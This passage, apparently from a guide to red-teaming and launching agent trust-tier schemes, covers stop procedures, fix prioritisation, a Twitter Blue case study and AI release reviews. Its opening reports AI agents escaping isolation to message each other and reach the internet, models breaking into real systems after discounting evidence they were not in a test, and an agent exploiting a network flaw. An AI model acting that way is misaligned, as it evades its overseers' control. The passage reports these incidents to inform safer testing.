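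日本時事新聞 reports that the agents were supposed to be separate, but left each other messages by writing files to an internal service for obtaining software components. They also reached the internet through this service. It became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the problem as a security incident the next day.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told the tests were simulations, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. An agent may therefore behave worse when it believes it is in a test, which is dangerous if the belief is wrong.

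A trial of a tier scheme can easily affect live systems by mistake. For example, a copy of a refund system that still has the bank's real password will pay real refunds. The copy should have its own passwords, and before each trial someone should try to reach the live systems from inside it with a harmless request, such as a payment of zero. After the trial, the company should remove the test results from agents' records so that an honest agent doesn't lose its tier because of them.

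Someone also has to be ready to stop the test. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training exploited a faulty network setting and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking 3 minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

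OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But most of the delay may come before anyone gives the order, as with AWS's emergency stop.

### Fixing, accepting and retesting

By the end of the trials, the team will probably have more findings than it can fix before launch. A table like this hypothetical one, for a refund scheme, can help it decide what to do first:

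| Finding | Worst loss before someone stops it | Attack cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty employees can write T4 into the trust database | $50,000 | Almost nothing | Fix before launch |
| One complaint can get an honest agent demoted | $5,000 | One email | Fix before launch |
| An agent can reach T3 on trivial tasks | $1,000 | $2 | Fix before launch |
| A vetted customer can resell access | $1,000 | $500 | Launch with a usage cap and check monthly |
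| Two reviewers can approve each other's agents | $200 | Two people risk their jobs | Accept for six months |

The losses an attack could cause determine the order of fixes, and the cost of the attack gives a rough idea of how many people might try it. A high cost is less reassuring when the attacker doesn't care about profit or the damage is permanent. If an attack could destroy the only copy of an archive, the company should fix the flaw even if the attack costs more than any thief could gain.

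Majumdar and colleagues expect organisations to track the risks their testers find, rank them, make fixes and check that the fixes haven't created new problems, but they don't expect them to deal with every risk. For example, raising AWS's safety floor also gives hostile reviewers more power, so the team would have to repeat the test of unfair refusals. For each risk it accepts, the team should record who accepted it, why, and when they will reconsider.

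Someone also needs the power to stop the launch. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI overhauled its safety rules in August 2026 because it considered the original framework, largely written in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. The advisory group and the board committee still have their roles.

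The board committee can halt a release, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally requested a delay twice.

One named person and a deputy can probably decide whether to launch a tier scheme, and most companies won't need a board committee. This works only if neither is responsible for meeting the launch date and the launch needs a signature. If it goes ahead unless someone objects, it could be approved simply because nobody read the request. The two should also agree in advance what would stop a launch that has already begun, such as two unauthorised payments by T3 agents in a week.

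The old results stop being reliable when something they depended on changes. A company should test again when:

- It changes the score, thresholds, permissions or approval rules, even to make them stricter.
- Agents get a new model, prompt or tool.
- New people can send text to the agents.
- A tier becomes more valuable, for example because the refund limit rises from $500 to $5,000.
- An attack becomes cheaper, or a similar scheme elsewhere suffers one.
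- A year has passed since the last test.

Most of these changes need only a partial test. For instance, a higher refund limit affects what an attacker can gain but not how an agent proves its identity.

### Twitter Blue

In November 2022, Twitter changed its verification scheme after its own staff had described the main risks in writing. Twitter had introduced verified accounts in 2009, when the baseball manager Tony La Russa sued the company over an account that parodied him. The blue check mark was meant to prevent impersonation. *Account Verification on Social Media* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) explains that accounts had to be active, notable and authentic to be verified, and that showing authenticity involved proof of identity such as a photo of a driving licence.

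By 2022, more than 420,000 accounts had the mark, and people relied on it to recognise official information about elections or hurricane evacuations. Elon Musk bought Twitter that October and wanted to include the mark in Twitter Blue, a paid subscription. Mac and Conger (2024), in *How Elon Musk Got Tangled Up in Blue*, report that Musk gave Esther Crawford, a director of product management, ten days to make the change or risk being fired.

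On 31 October, Crawford's team proposed giving paying subscribers a white badge, so that people could tell them apart from accounts Twitter had checked. To show why this mattered, the team mocked up a post in which a fake "JoeB1den" account announced a nuclear war with Russia. One of Musk's advisers objected that a white badge would make subscribers feel like second-class citizens and put them off buying, and Musk vetoed the proposal.

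The next day, Twitter's trust and safety team circulated a seven-page list of recommendations, which the newsletter Platformer later obtained. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* describes two risks that the team labelled P0, its highest category:

- Scammers might pay for the badge whenever they expected to gain more than it cost.
- Impostors might pose as world leaders, advertisers, election officials and other prominent people, because Twitter would lose a signal it used to enforce its rules against impersonation.

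The team also warned that Twitter had no automated way to remove badges. According to Platformer's sources, Musk was briefed, and Crawford seemed sympathetic to many of the concerns but declined any suggestion that would delay the launch. The team did win support for a separate "official" badge for some prominent accounts.

Twitter moved the launch from 7 to 9 November, the day after the US midterm elections. On launch day, an engineer asked Musk how serious the harm would have to be for Twitter to bring back some way to tell the accounts apart. Musk suggested death or serious injury, then said that anything "beyond annoyance or mild confusion" would be enough.

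More than 78,000 people had subscribed by that evening. Ortutay (2022) reported in *Twitter blue checkmarks go offline after wave of imposter accounts* that subscribers needed only a phone, a credit card and $8 a month. Impostors posed as Nintendo, Lockheed Martin and Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX. A fake Kari Lake, the Republican candidate for governor of Arizona, conceded the election before the count was over. A fake account for the drug company Eli Lilly announced that insulin was free. Twitter took six hours to remove that post, according to Platformer, or about eight, according to Xiao and colleagues.

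On 10 November, major advertisers threatened to leave unless Twitter dealt with the fakes, and Musk told an engineer to turn the service off. Eli Lilly paused its advertising the next day. The grey "official" labels were little help, because Twitter had withdrawn them within hours of introducing them and began restoring them only that night. Fortune (2022) reported that public safety authorities now had to convince people that their accounts were authentic.

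*Twitter resumes selling blue check marks to users* (Wagner, 2022) describes the changes Twitter made when it resumed sales on 12 December. Subscribers needed a valid phone number. Anyone who changed their user name or photo lost the mark until Twitter had reviewed the change, and Twitter could suspend rule-breakers without a refund. Businesses would get a gold mark and political accounts a grey one. Twitter still didn't require proof of identity for a blue mark.

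### What Twitter could have known

The trust and safety team correctly predicted whom impostors would imitate and why selling the mark would make this easier. Other parts of the story are clear mainly in hindsight. Musk was considering $99 a year when the team circulated its list, and Platformer argued after the launch that the $8 price made impersonation an impulse purchase for people who wanted to mock a brand. The post about insulin was partly satire, so the team's point about scammers' profits wouldn't have applied to everyone willing to pay. The risks Platformer quotes also don't include advertisers forcing a shutdown within two days.

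Later research also cast doubt on the remedies. Xiao and colleagues surveyed 299 people in the US in January 2023 and found that more than half misunderstood Twitter's criteria for the blue mark, and over 80% misunderstood the criteria for the gold and grey marks. A white badge might have confused people too. The researchers also found that accounts promoting cryptocurrencies were disproportionately likely to gain a blue mark after the change, which suggests some people were exploiting the confusion.

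Twitter could have tested this warning in an afternoon. International Business Times recounts that a Washington Post reporter impersonated Senator Ed Markey using a spare iPhone and a credit card. A Twitter employee could have tried the same thing on a copy of the site before launch. The warning can seem more impressive now than it should, because reporters are more likely to publish warnings that came true.

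Shadow mode probably wouldn't have helped as much. Some impostors bought the mark and then changed their user names to those of famous people or brands, which would have been pointless if nobody could see the mark. Releasing the mark to 1% of users would have reduced the number of impostors, but one fake drug company can do a lot of damage. The review of name changes that Twitter added in December dealt with the problem more directly.

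### What current release reviews cover

Twitter's launch changed what a badge meant and who could get one. Today's most detailed release reviews might not cover a change like that, because they are mostly about new AI models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts that monitoring raised while employees were using the model. If the evidence isn't good enough, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

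OpenAI is also working towards *safety cases*, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described them as an aspiration, and its guidelines applied to training runs.

These reviews only partly cover changes to oversight. OpenAI counts its vetted-access programmes among its safeguards, including Daybreak, which gives approved security specialists access to stronger capabilities. A review of a new model may therefore consider who can use Daybreak. But the published accounts don't mention any review that would start if OpenAI made Daybreak easier to join without changing the model.

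OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar gap. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal use where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight controls, but a company can also weaken those controls itself. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that updates are due when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, with a formal review at least once a year. A new payment tool might count as an integration, but a lower promotion threshold probably wouldn't. AWS's delivery gate wouldn't detect a lower threshold either, because the agent wouldn't have changed.

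A company could close this gap by treating each change to its tier scheme as a release that needs a short safety case. Suppose it wants to raise the T3 refund limit from $200 to $500 a day. The claim might be that no operator can steal more than $1,000 through T3. The evidence would be a daily limit shared by all of an operator's agents and a drill in which staff stopped the false refunds within two days. This holds only if one operator can't register as two, so testers should try to do that. If the second registration gets its own $500 limit, the claim is false and the change should wait.
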